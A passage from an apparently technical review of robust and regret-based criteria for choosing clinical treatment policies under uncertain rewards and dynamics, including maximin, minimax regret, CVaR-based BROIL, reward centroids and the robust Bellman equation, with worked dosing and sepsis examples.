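The first constraint keeps *t* at or below the return under every reward, so maximising *t* maximises the lowest return. The second contains the balance equations, where *p*₀(*s*) is the share of patients who start in state *s*. A model the size of ICU-Sepsis requires solving for 17,900 occupancies, and each additional clinician's reward adds only one inequality. The resulting policy gives treatment *a* in state *s* with probability μ(*s*, *a*) divided by the total occupancy of *s*.

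This policy uses only the patient's current state. A policy that used the whole history could not do better, because its return under every reward depends only on its occupancy measure, and some policy that uses only the current state has the same measure. This argument fails when the dynamics are uncertain, because one policy then has several occupancy measures.

The list also covers every compromise between its members, because averaging the panel's rewards cannot lower a policy's worst return.

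Many reward sets are polytopes with too many corners to list, but linear programming duality makes listing them unnecessary. If the set contains every *r* with *Cr* ≤ *d*, the lowest return for a given μ equals the highest value of −*d* · λ over all λ ≥ 0 with *C*ᵀλ = −μ. Substituting this for the inner minimum leaves a single linear programme that maximises over μ and λ. Sets with curved boundaries usually lead to convex programmes, which are also tractable.

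The shape of the reward set affects which policy is chosen. If the total error in a best-guess reward (the square root of the summed squared errors) is at most ρ, the lowest return is the best-guess return minus ρ times the length of the vector μ. This favours policies that spread μ over many states and treatments. If every entry of the reward may instead be wrong by up to ρ independently, the deduction is ρ times the sum of μ. In a discounted model that never ends, this sum is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the uncertainty does not affect the choice. In a model that ends at discharge or death, the deduction is larger for policies that lead to longer courses of illness.

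Several policies can share the best guarantee, and some may return less than others under one reward without returning more under any other. If one policy returns 90 under both of two rewards and another returns 90 and 95, both guarantee 90. Grand-Clément shows that at least one maximin policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every reward and better under at least one. An analyst can find such a policy by fixing *t* at its best value and then maximising the average return.

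Choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of rewards does not require rectangularity, the assumption that each state's parameters can take their worst values independently. For rewards, that assumption would let survival count heavily in one state and hardly at all in the next. A set of complete reward functions avoids this because each function applies the same values in every state.

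Without rectangularity, however, the maximin policy can depend on which patients arrive. An example from Grand-Clément, put in clinical terms, has two kinds of patient and an unknown value θ between 0 and 1. For the first kind, the reward is 1 − θ for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 2. For the second kind, it is 0 for treatment 1 and 2θ − 1 for treatment 2. If only the second kind arrives, the maximin policy always gives treatment 1. If both kinds arrive equally often, it gives treatment 1 to the first kind and splits the second kind evenly between the treatments. The average reward is then 0.25 whatever θ is, because a higher θ lowers the first kind's average reward by as much as it raises the second's.

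Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a maximin policy may stop being optimal when only the case mix changes. A hospital with a different case mix may therefore have to solve the problem again, even if the rewards and dynamics are the same.

### How it differs from imitation

The maximin policy can differ from imitation, as in this example adapted from a problem with two routes through a grid in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*. Clinicians use strategy A, which scores 100 under weighting 1 and 70 under weighting 2. Strategy B scores 90 under both. The analyst assumes that clinicians score at most ε = 25 below the best policy. Both weightings are consistent with this assumption, because A is best under weighting 1 and only 20 below B under weighting 2. Maximin therefore chooses B, whose lowest score is 90 compared with 70 for A, while imitation chooses A.

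Apprenticeship learning looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under every basic reward. It selects A, because B does worse than the expert's policy under weighting 1. Maximin selects B, which guarantees a score of 90, while A guarantees only 70. Mixing the two policies does not improve the worst case, because any use of A lowers the score under weighting 2. If weighting 1 is correct, B scores 10 points less than A.

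The possible gain depends on the tolerance ε. If ε were 10, the consistent rewards would be the averages that give weighting 1 a share of at least one third, and A would guarantee 80. If ε were 0, that share would be at least two thirds, and A would guarantee 90, the same as B.

At the hospital that produced the records, clinicians are within ε of the best policy under every ε-consistent reward, so the method can improve on their policy by at most ε, the shortfall the analyst assumes. When ε is 0, their policy is already a maximin policy. The method can improve on it by more where the dynamics or the features differ, because the clinicians' policy need not be near-optimal there.

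### When the best policy is a coin toss

Another example from Grand-Clément has one state and two treatments. Under one reward, the first treatment earns 1 at each step and the second earns 0. Under the other reward, the values are reversed. A policy that gives the first treatment with probability *x* guarantees the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x* per step, which is highest when *x* is one half. Always giving the same treatment guarantees 0.

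In a clinical version, one treatment might keep a patient alert while the other relieves pain, and nobody knows which matters more. The guarantee of one half is an average calculated before the coin toss. After the toss, the patient receives one treatment, which is worth nothing under one of the two rewards. The guarantee therefore describes average results over many patients and does not protect an individual patient from receiving the wrong treatment.

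Grand-Clément warns that randomised treatment may be hard to explain to practitioners because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. Clinical trials randomise to learn which treatment works, but a maximin policy randomises to hedge between views of what matters, and nobody learns anything from the result. If the unknown is what the patient values, asking the patient is better than randomising. Randomisation is easier to defend when the patient cannot answer and clinicians already treat similar patients differently.

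The example also shows the value of asking. If the decision-maker could see the reward after the first step, a random first choice would reveal which treatment to continue. The expected return would be 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ), compared with 1/(2(1 − γ)) for repeated coin tosses. With γ = 0.9, these are 9.5 and 5. But the guarantee does not improve if the set also contains every average of the two rewards, because under the equal average both treatments earn one half, whatever the decision-maker learns.

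When only the rewards are uncertain, the possible combinations of returns form a polytope whose corners belong to deterministic policies. With *K* rewards, choosing at random among at most *K* deterministic policies, once for each patient, therefore achieves the best worst-case return. For two rewards, a hospital would randomly assign each patient to one of two written protocols on admission and would not need to randomize again every four hours.

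Ruling out randomisation leaves the guarantee unchanged in the example of strategies A and B but eliminates it in the example of the two treatments. Finding the best deterministic policy is also harder, because the problem is no longer a linear programme. But an analyst can easily check any deterministic policy by computing its return under each reward. Requiring a deterministic policy lowers the guarantee by at most the gap between the linear programme's *t* and the lowest of these returns.

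### Searching a reward set that nobody can list

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* solves the maximin problem for rewards of the form *w* · φ(*s*), where the weights form the ε-consistent set and each lies between −1 and 1. As there is one constraint *t* ≤ *w* · μ for every consistent *w*, a direct list would be infinite. (Here μ holds the expected discounted feature totals.)

The solution uses separation oracles. A separation oracle for a convex set is a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in the set or returns an inequality that the point violates and every member of the set satisfies. To test proposed weights *w′*, the procedure computes the best policy for *w′*. If the expert falls more than ε short of it, *w′* is inconsistent, and the violated inequality is

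*w* · μ_E ≥ *w* · μ_{w′} − ε,

where μ_E and μ_{w′} are the feature totals of the expert and of the best policy for *w′*.

The method also needs an oracle for feature totals, to determine whether any policy can achieve a proposed μ. A classic theorem in optimisation shows that any efficient method for maximising linear functions over a polytope can also be used to separate points from it efficiently. Maximising *w* · μ over achievable totals means solving an ordinary MDP with weights *w*, so any MDP solver can provide this second oracle.

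The ellipsoid method then finds the maximin totals:

1. Start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the answer, and propose the totals μ and the guarantee *t* at its centre.
2. Check that some policy can achieve μ. If not, the oracle returns a violated inequality.
3. If μ is achievable, find the consistent weights that give it the lowest return, and check that *t* is no higher than that return. If it is higher, these weights supply the violated inequality.
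4. Use the inequality to cut away part of the ellipsoid, enclose the rest in a smaller one, and repeat. If the proposal passes both checks, look for a higher *t*.

The search returns a list of feature totals, which must still be converted into a policy. While checking those totals, the oracle solved MDPs for many different reward weights, and the returned totals are a weighted average of the totals of the policies it found. A final linear programme recovers the coefficients of that average, and the maximin policy draws one of these policies at random, using the coefficients as probabilities. The procedure runs in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice because each step of one ellipsoid search requires another ellipsoid search.

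A faster version uses the follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm to treat the problem as a game between two players, one choosing policies and the other choosing consistent weights. In each round, the first player picks the best policy for the sum of all past weights plus random noise. The second picks the consistent weights that give the lowest return on the sum of all past feature totals, also plus noise. After *T* rounds, the final policy follows one of the *T* policies, chosen at random with equal probability.

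The noise ensures that each player does nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, with a total shortfall of at most *B*. If μₜ and *w*ₜ are the choices in round *t*, the argument takes three steps:

min over *w* of Σ μₜ · *w* ≥ Σ μₜ · *w*ₜ − *B*

≥ max over μ of Σ μ · *w*ₜ − 2*B*

≥ *T* × (the maximin value) − 2*B*.

Dividing by *T* shows that the averaged policy is within 2*B*/*T* of the best guarantee. Because *B* grows only with √*T*, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. For *k* features, it is at most *k*²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√*T*, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. Other algorithms for these games, such as multiplicative weights, would have to store a separate number for every deterministic policy, which is impossible for a model of realistic size.

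The bound is very loose. With 5 features, 5,000 rounds and ξ = 0.05, it allows an error of about 4.6, even though returns are assumed to be at most 5 in absolute value. In practice, the algorithm seemed to settle much sooner, taking about 325 rounds and 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer for a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features.

When a problem is large, each MDP can often be solved only approximately. The oracle may then accept weights slightly outside the consistent set, and the accepted weights may not form a convex set. The algorithm still works, but with an additional error that a more accurate solver reduces.

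For a finite clinical model with known transition probabilities, a single linear programme can replace these searches. A reward is ε-consistent exactly when some list of state values *v* satisfies the earlier inverse-optimisation inequalities (without the equality for the expert's choices) and the average of *v* over starting patients is at most ε above the clinicians' return. These conditions are linear, so duality turns the maximin problem into one programme of manageable size. The oracles are more useful when a solver can find good policies but nobody can write down the transition probabilities.

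### Several experts, and features that none of them met

The method can combine experts who work in different environments if they share the same true weights. Each expert has a separate tolerance, and the reward set keeps only the weights that every expert's behaviour allows. Adding an expert can therefore raise the guarantee but not lower it. The method suits two hospitals whose clinicians want the same things for different patients. If the clinicians want different things, requiring a reward to fit both groups could exclude both groups' true weights.

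The policy can also be used in an environment that differs from the experts' environments, as long as the features have the same meaning. A feature that no expert encountered adds nothing to any policy's totals in the training environment, so the records don't limit its weight. In the worst case, its weight is therefore the lowest value the analyst allows, here −1.

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* tested this on grids with different types of terrain. An expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four terrain types, each carrying a penalty between 0 and 0.5, to reach a goal worth 10. The algorithm then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. In 100 runs, the maximin policy never entered the new terrain and used the four known types in about the same proportions as the expert. The comparison policy, which had the true penalties for the known terrain and a random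 penalty between 0 and 1 for the new terrain, often crossed the new terrain. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maximin policy kept further away from the new terrain but could not avoid it completely.

In this work, "safe" means robust to a misspecified reward. The experiment measured how often the policies entered the new terrain, not how much return they gave up to avoid it. The maximin policy would still have avoided the new terrain if it had been the best of the five. If a hospital introduced a better drug and recorded it as a new feature, the policy would avoid the drug until an expert had used it.

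A second experiment shows this drawback. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 for every step. One expert had learned with an added zone on the left that carried a penalty of 2 per step, and another with a zone on the right that gave a reward of 2 per step. The algorithm then faced both zones. With records from the first expert only, it stayed in a narrow range near the centre and avoided both zones, even the one with the reward. With records from both experts, it moved further to the right. The results from these small artificial tasks show how the criterion behaves, but not that it would benefit patients.

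### Bounding the reward set

The worst case cannot rank policies if the reward set is unbounded. Potential shaping can lower every policy's return by any amount without changing how well the reward fits clinicians' decisions, so every policy's lowest return is minus infinity.

Minimax regret cancels this shift by comparing each policy with the best one for the same reward, but it still needs a bound. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a counterexample in which an expert always chooses the first of three actions and the policy must then work in an environment with different dynamics. One reward that fits the expert is zero for every action in the starting state and *k* everywhere else. Another is *k* for the first action in the starting state, *k* in the second state, and zero otherwise.

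In the new environment, a policy that always chooses the first action stays in the starting state. Under the first reward, it loses γ*k*/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy, or 9*k* when γ is 0.9. Under the second reward, any policy that sometimes chooses another action loses an amount proportional to *k*. Because *k* has no upper limit, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss, so all policies tie under the criterion.

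The usual remedy is to restrict every entry of the reward to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias this range introduces. The range also allows a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. Every policy earns 0 under that reward, so no policy's worst-case return can exceed 0, and all policies whose return is never negative tie. Fixing the scale, as in the earlier dosing example, removes the zero reward.

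A bounded set of rewards with a fixed scale can still give an arbitrary answer, because the worst case depends on where each reward has its zero. In that example, the first patient's probabilities of survival and arrhythmia are 0.70 and 0.20 on the high dose, and 0.64 and 0.08 on the low dose. The survival weight *w* is between 0.61 and 0.87. If survival adds *w* to the reward and an arrhythmia subtracts 1 − *w*, both doses have their lowest value at *w* = 0.61. The high dose then has a value of 0.35 and the low dose 0.36, so the maximin policy gives the low dose.

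If death instead has a reward of −*w* and survival a reward of 0, the value of both doses falls by exactly *w*, and clinicians' choices are just as consistent with the rewards as before. But both doses now have their lowest value at the largest *w*, where the high dose is worth −0.29 and the low dose −0.32, so the maximin policy gives the high dose. The evidence and the trade-offs are the same in both versions. Anyone who uses the criterion therefore has to justify the zero point of each reward, for example by agreeing on an outcome that has the same value under all of them.

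### What an entropy bonus protects against

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also produces randomised policies. It maximises the expected return plus α times the entropy of the treatment probabilities at each step, which favours randomness. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same idea to infer a reward, but here the reward is given. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) argue that maximising this objective is equivalent to solving a game in which an opponent chooses the reward.

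For a single decision between *n* treatments, the opponent's options can be written out. Consider every reward *r′* that satisfies

(1/*n*) Σₐ exp((*r*(*a*) − *r′*(*a*))/α) ≤ 1.

The lowest expected value of a policy over this set is its expected value under *r*, plus the entropy bonus, minus α log *n*. The last term is the same for every policy, so the maximum-entropy policy is the maximin policy for this set. Under the inequality, the opponent can lower one treatment's reward by almost α log *n*, but only by raising others. With two treatments and α = 1, for example, lowering one reward by 0.5 requires raising the other by at least 1.05.

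The protection therefore covers only one set around a best-guess reward, and α determines the set's size. Suppose two doses give survival chances of 0.70 and 0.64. With α = 1, the policy gives the better dose 51.5% of the time. With α = 0.02, it gives the better dose 95% of the time, but protects only against errors of less than 0.014 in that dose's value. This set has no connection to the rewards that fit clinicians' decisions, so an entropy bonus cannot replace a reward set inferred from records.

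A maximum-entropy policy also gives every treatment some of the time, including dangerous ones, unless the modeller excludes them. Eysenbach and Levine note that many studies train such a policy but evaluate a deterministic version. That version loses the guarantee, which depends on randomisation.

They also show that an entropy bonus can help when the goal is unknown. In their example, a physician does not know which illness a patient has and prescribes a drug at each visit until one works. Choosing each drug with probability proportional to √*p*, where *p* is the probability that the drug is the right one, minimizes the average number of visits. This is the maximum-entropy policy for a reward of ½ log *p* with α = 1.

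Suppose that one drug cures 80% of patients and another cures the remaining 20%. Always prescribing the first would never cure the second group. The square-root rule prescribes the first drug two thirds of the time and takes 1.8 visits on average to cure a patient, compared with 2 if the physician prescribed it 80% of the time. But this result assumes that the physician doesn't remember which drug a patient has already tried. A physician who switches to the second drug after the first fails needs only 1.2 visits on average and has no reason to randomise.

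## Regret, tail risk and averaging as alternatives to the worst case

Under maximin, one pessimistic reward can determine the choice. In the earlier example, strategy A, which clinicians use, scores 100 under weighting 1 and 70 under weighting 2, while B scores 90 under both, so maximin chooses B. Suppose an analyst adds a third weighting that hardly anyone finds plausible, under which A scores 65 and B scores 60. These are now the lowest scores, so maximin switches to A. It ignores the other two weightings, even though they are more plausible and the strategies differ more under them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, regard maximin policies as overly conservative. Their example is a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava.

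Maximin is usually defended as a way to be cautious when errors are irreversible, but this defence is weaker when every option can do permanent harm. A clinician who learns too late that a patient dreaded dialysis more than the model assumed cannot undo the kidney damage. But a maximin policy that avoids a new drug because no expert has used it can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die whom the drug would have saved.

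### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares a policy with the best policy under the same reward, instead of looking at its return alone. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three stages. The regret of policy π under reward *r* is

Reg(π, *r*) = max over π′ of J(π′, *r*) − J(π, *r*).

Its maximum regret over the reward set R is

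MaxReg(π) = max over *r* in R of Reg(π, *r*),

and the minimax-regret policy solves

min over π of MaxReg(π).

Minimax regret can be treated as a game against an adversary who sees the policy and picks the reward that makes its regret largest, together with the best policy for that reward. If the chosen policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set. This guarantee is only relative to other policies, so a policy can have no regret and still give poor results if every alternative does too.

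Strategy B is 10 points behind A under weighting 1, and A is 20 points behind B under weighting 2. If a share *x* of patients receives A, the regret is 10(1 − *x*) under weighting 1 and 20*x* under weighting 2. The larger of the two is smallest at *x* = 1/3, where both are 6.67, compared with a maximum regret of 10 if everyone receives B. This mixture's lowest expected return is 83.3, compared with 90 for B. Adding the implausible third weighting does not change the best share, because the mixture's regret under it is 3.3.

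Regret also doesn't depend on the zero point. In the earlier dosing example, maximin chose the low dose if survival was rewarded and the high dose if death was penalized. In both versions, the advantage of the high dose ranges from −0.010 to 0.036, so its maximum regret is 0.010 and that of the low dose is 0.036. A doctor who minimizes maximum regret and has to choose one dose for everyone would therefore choose the high dose in both versions. The scale still matters, because doubling every score under weighting 1 raises B's regret there to 20, and the best mixture then gives A to half the patients.

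A drawback of using maximum regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a strategy C scores 125 under weighting 1 and 0 under weighting 2. With only these two weightings, the maximum regret becomes 25 for A, 35 for B and 90 for C. A hospital that wants a single protocol would therefore switch from B to A, although their scores have not changed. The analyst therefore has to decide which treatments count as available before computing regret.

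### Finding the adversary's answer

For a short list of rewards, minimax regret is about as easy to compute as maximin. The analyst solves the MDP once for each reward to find the best return, then uses one linear programme to minimise the largest shortfall. Minimax regret becomes harder to compute when inequalities define the reward set and it has too many corners to list. A policy's return is linear in the reward, but its regret is convex because it also includes the best return achievable under that reward. Maximising a convex function can require checking a huge number of corners. Xu and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard, according to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011), which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

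Regan and Boutilier begin with a few of the adversary's possible answers and find the best policy against them. They then search for the answer that gives this policy the largest regret, add it to the list, and repeat until no answer gives more regret than those already listed. The list usually stays short, but each search is an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. A model the size of ICU-Sepsis would need 17,900 such variables. Allowing fractional values makes the search much faster, and in small random models the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the faster version can underestimate the regret, so its result is no longer a guarantee.

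The adversary's policy must be the best one for some reward in the set. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls such policies nondominated. In the dosing example, if the survival weight can be anything from 0 to 1, three of the four deterministic policies are nondominated: the low dose for both kinds of patient, the high dose for the first kind only, and the high dose for both. Giving the high dose only to the second kind is not the best policy at any weight, because they gain less from it than the first kind do, at the same risk. Given a complete list of nondominated policies, one can solve a small linear programme for each policy instead of the integer programme. In tests on very small models, this took roughly a tenth of the time.

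Their πWitness algorithm builds the list as follows:

1. Start with the best policy for any reward in the set.
2. Take a policy from the list and change its first treatment in one state.
3. Look for a reward under which the altered policy beats every policy on the list. If there is one, add the best policy for that reward.
4. Stop when no single change to any listed policy leads to such a reward.

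The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate numbers define the reward. In random models with 64 states, the list averaged 2 policies when two numbers defined the reward, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight, and the running time rose from about a second to 22 hours. With the form of the reward fixed, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from 3.5 to 11. Computing the list is therefore manageable for a clinical reward with a few weights, but not for one with a separate value for every state and dose.

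Oh and Kim speed up the search by using the geometry of the reward set. Each nondominated policy is best in one flat-sided region, and together these regions cover the set. Their algorithm moves from each region into its neighbours, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. An approximate version follows random straight lines through the set. Models with 64 states and four reward dimensions had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. The approximate version found about 730 of them in 26 seconds, enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 5%. A version of πWitness that stopped early took 243 seconds to reach the same accuracy.

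### Questions that reduce regret

An analyst can also shrink the reward set by asking people about their values. Suppose the true reward is a weighted average of the two weightings in the A/B example, with an unknown share *p* for weighting 1. Strategy A is better when *p* is above 2/3, and B is better when it is below. If clinicians can say whether *p* is above or below 2/3, the regret falls to zero, even though the exact value of *p* remains uncertain.

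Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for a given state and action is at least *b*, the midpoint of its current range, so each answer halves the range. People find such numbers hard to judge, but the question can be posed as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. For example, a clinician could compare certain survival on long-term dialysis with an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of death. If full recovery is worth 1 and death 0, preferring the certain outcome means survival on dialysis is worth at least 0.8.

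Their main strategy for choosing questions multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy or the adversary's policy visits that state-action pair. If neither policy visits the pair, narrowing its range does not reduce regret. They compared this strategy with one that always asks about the widest range, using 20 random models with 50 unknown rewards each. The main strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original but lowered regret more slowly.

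A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. When a maximin policy guided the choice of questions instead, the questions covered 68% of the pairs, and the resulting policies were worse. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove nondominated policies as the answers come in, because the full list is usually too long to be useful.

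Clinicians would be harder to question than these simulated users, who always answered correctly. A hundred questions would also take much of a panel's time. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that people may also confuse how bad a state is in itself with what it leads to. The intensivist who reviewed the hypotension rewards noted that a doctor may act at a blood pressure of 55 to keep it from falling to 47. If such a doctor rated 55 by the danger ahead, the model would count that danger twice, once in the reward and once in the dynamics. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare whole courses, or counts of the important events in them.

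### Percentiles and tail averages

If the analyst can give each reward a probability, an implausible reward no longer has to count as much as a plausible one. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, propose percentile criteria as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views. Ghatrani (2021), in *Percentile and inverse optimization in Markov decision processes*, states the basic problem as

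maximise *y* subject to Pr(J(π, *r*) ≥ *y*) ≥ β.

With β = 0.95, this finds the policy that maximizes the return it reaches or exceeds with 95% probability. The probability reflects uncertainty about which reward is correct, not variation in patient outcomes.

The problem is tractable if the rewards have a joint normal distribution with mean *m* and covariance matrix Σ. A policy with occupancy measure μ then has a normally distributed expected return, and the value to maximise is

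μ · *m* − *z*√(μᵀΣμ),

where *z* is about 1.64 for β = 0.95. This is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. If the errors in different rewards are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the deduction is *z*σ times the length of μ. Maximin makes the same deduction when the total error in the rewards is at most *z*σ, so the two criteria choose the same policy. For general reward distributions, however, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning (2016)* reports that the percentile problem is NP-hard.

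A percentile also ignores how bad the remaining cases are. If weighting 1 has a probability of 0.8, A reaches 100 with 80% probability, and this would still be true if A scored 0 under weighting 2. Brown and colleagues therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the least favourable rewards that together have probability 1 − α. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), maximises

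λ × E[J(π, *r*)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR(J(π, *r*)),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the mean. When α is 0, the tail includes every reward and CVaR is simply the mean. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the lowest return, as in maximin.

For *N* sampled rewards, BROIL is a single linear programme. It uses the fact that CVaR equals the highest value, over all thresholds σ, of

σ − E[max(0, σ − J(π, *r*))]/(1 − α).

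Here σ is a level of return, not a standard deviation. The programme has the usual balance equations, plus one extra variable for the threshold and one for each sampled reward's shortfall below it. It does not require rectangularity. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One test of the method used a factory machine with four stages of ageing. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. The test used 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.99. The policy never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the two stages before it. Intermediate values of λ reduced expected return a little and greatly improved returns in the tail.

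A second version replaces the return with the difference between the policy's return and the expert's. In a small grid where the expert had crossed only white cells, the first version took a shortcut through a red cell whose reward was unknown, while the second avoided red cells when λ was 0. Both versions did better on average and in the tail than two older IRL methods, but this comparison used the same distribution of rewards that BROIL had optimised for, and neither experiment involved patients.

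Brown and colleagues say that BROIL "does not guarantee safety". In BROIL's CVaR, the worst 5% are the least favourable 5% of reward functions, not the 5% of patients who do worst. Because J(π, *r*) is already an average over patients, a policy with a good CVaR can still be very bad for one patient in twenty.

### Planning for the average reward

Lazzati and Metelli minimise the average regret over the rewards that fit an expert's decisions. The best achievable return under each reward does not depend on the chosen policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. Because return is linear in the reward, the policy that does this is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid, and finding it only requires solving an ordinary MDP.

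The result of averaging depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal before anyone has seen data. They bound the value of each state and the loss from choosing a worse action, rather than the rewards. With suitable bounds, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal in the expert's environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

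For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in the states the expert visited, up to a change of scale. In states that never appear in the records, the estimate gives each of *n* actions a reward of 1/*n*. If the expert's choices follow the maximum-entropy model, the centroid is log π_E(*a* | *s*), where π_E is the expert's policy. In the dosing example, clinicians gave the first kind of patient the high dose 70% of the time, so the high dose gets a reward of log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 and the low dose gets log 0.3 ≈ −1.20. Estimating the centroid requires only the recorded choices, not a model of how patients respond.

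The formula also exposes a weakness. Planning with a reward that merely encodes behaviour, such as the earlier example of 1 for usual practice and 0 for anything else, reproduces good decisions in the expert's own environment if the expert was optimal. In a new environment, it tends to repeat the old actions. Lazzati and Metelli simulated this on a 10 by 10 grid where the arrow actions moved in the opposite direction from before. The policy repeated the expert's actions as far as possible in the states the expert had visited. At a hospital where patients respond differently to fluids, repeating the first hospital's doses could defeat the clinicians' purpose in giving them. A reward made of a few outcomes, such as survival and arrhythmias, avoids this because its average still refers to those outcomes.

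### The criteria applied to strategies A and B

The table compares the criteria using the original two weightings. For criteria that need probabilities, weighting 1 has a probability of 0.8. The last row gives equal weight to every average of the two weightings, which is simpler than Lazzati and Metelli's method.

| Criterion | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return (maximin) | 70 | 90 | B |
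| Largest regret | 20 | 10 | A for one third of patients (6.67) |
| Expected return | 94 | 90 | A |
| Return reached with 80% probability | 100 | 90 | A |
| Return reached with 90% probability | 70 | 90 | B |
| Average return in the worst fifth | 70 | 90 | B |
| Average gain over clinicians in the worst fifth | 0 | −10 | A |
| Return under the average reward | 85 | 90 | B |

A has the higher expected return whenever weighting 1 has a probability above 2/3. At a probability of 0.8, A gains 4 points on average but loses 20 in the worst fifth, so BROIL chooses it only if λ is above 5/6. With λ = 0, BROIL chooses A only if the tail covers more than 60% of the probability.

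The two rows on the worst fifth differ because a bad result is a loss relative to current care in one and a low return in the other. Clinicians already use A, so switching to B loses 10 points with 80% probability. Measuring gains against current care suits a reading of "safe" as doing no worse than clinicians, while measuring the return itself is closer to guaranteeing a level of performance.

The last row uses the earlier tolerance, ε = 25, which allows every average of the two weightings. Smaller tolerances exclude the averages that favour B most, so the strategies tie at 90 when ε is 10, and A leads 95 to 90 when ε is 0.

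### Where probabilities over clinical values could come from

Maximin and minimax regret do not use probabilities, but someone still has to decide which rewards to include. Leaving out the implausible third weighting has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

For the other criteria, Bayesian IRL can infer a distribution over rewards from clinicians' decisions. That distribution still depends on the prior, and it can put high probability on the wrong rewards if the records omit something that clinicians saw. Inverse reward design, which Brown and colleagues mention as another source, starts from a hand-written reward and infers a distribution over the rewards its designer may have meant. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (2021)* extends BROIL by inferring the distribution from preferences between recorded courses. Clinicians could state these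 preferences directly, or analysts could derive them from discharge summaries, as Tan and colleagues did.

Survey results can mean two different things. If 80% of clinicians favour weighting 1, the analyst might treat 0.8 as the probability that it is correct. If the question is what patients value, 80% may instead be the share of patients who hold those values. The worst fifth are then real people who would be better off with B, and averaging overrides their preferences. If the hospital asked each patient, it could use A for the 80% and B for the rest, which gives an average of 98, compared with 94 for using A for everyone.

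When nobody can justify a single distribution, an analyst can consider several. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) defines a collection of possible distributions using nested sets of parameter values, each with its own confidence level. As a simpler example, suppose a panel agrees only that weighting 1 has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The expected return of A then lies between 88 and 97, so B has the better guarantee at 90. If the panel could raise the lower limit to 0.7, A would guarantee at least 91 and become the better choice.

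## Allowing for uncertainty in how patients respond

The criteria in the last two sections compare policies under different rewards but treat the dynamics as known. In practice an analyst estimates the transition probabilities from limited records, and a policy that looks best under the estimates may do badly if patients respond differently. The analyst can therefore write down a transition uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the transition probabilities that seem plausible, and look for the policy that solves

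max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

The resulting value is the policy's guaranteed return over 𝒫. The linear programme for uncertain rewards does not solve this problem, because a policy's occupancy measure depends on P.

### The robust Bellman equation

With known dynamics, the usual tool is the Bellman equation. It defines the value of a state as the highest achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum over the plausible dynamics:

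*v*(*s*) = max over π(· | *s*) of min over P in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) Σₛ′ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*v*(*s′*)].

The equation describes a game in each state, in which the decision-maker picks the treatment probabilities and an imaginary opponent then picks the plausible transition probabilities under which they perform worst. It can be solved by starting with any guess for *v*, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the result as the next guess. Grand-Clément shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has exactly one solution. With γ = 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, 459 passes are enough to cut the largest error to a hundredth of its initial size.

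The equation finds the worst plausible dynamics separately for each state, so its solution may combine one model's dynamics for a patient in shock with another model's dynamics for a patient in recovery. Rectangularity is the assumption that such combinations are themselves plausible. Without this assumption, the equation still has a solution, but it may not be the guarantee the analyst wants.

### Three kinds of rectangularity

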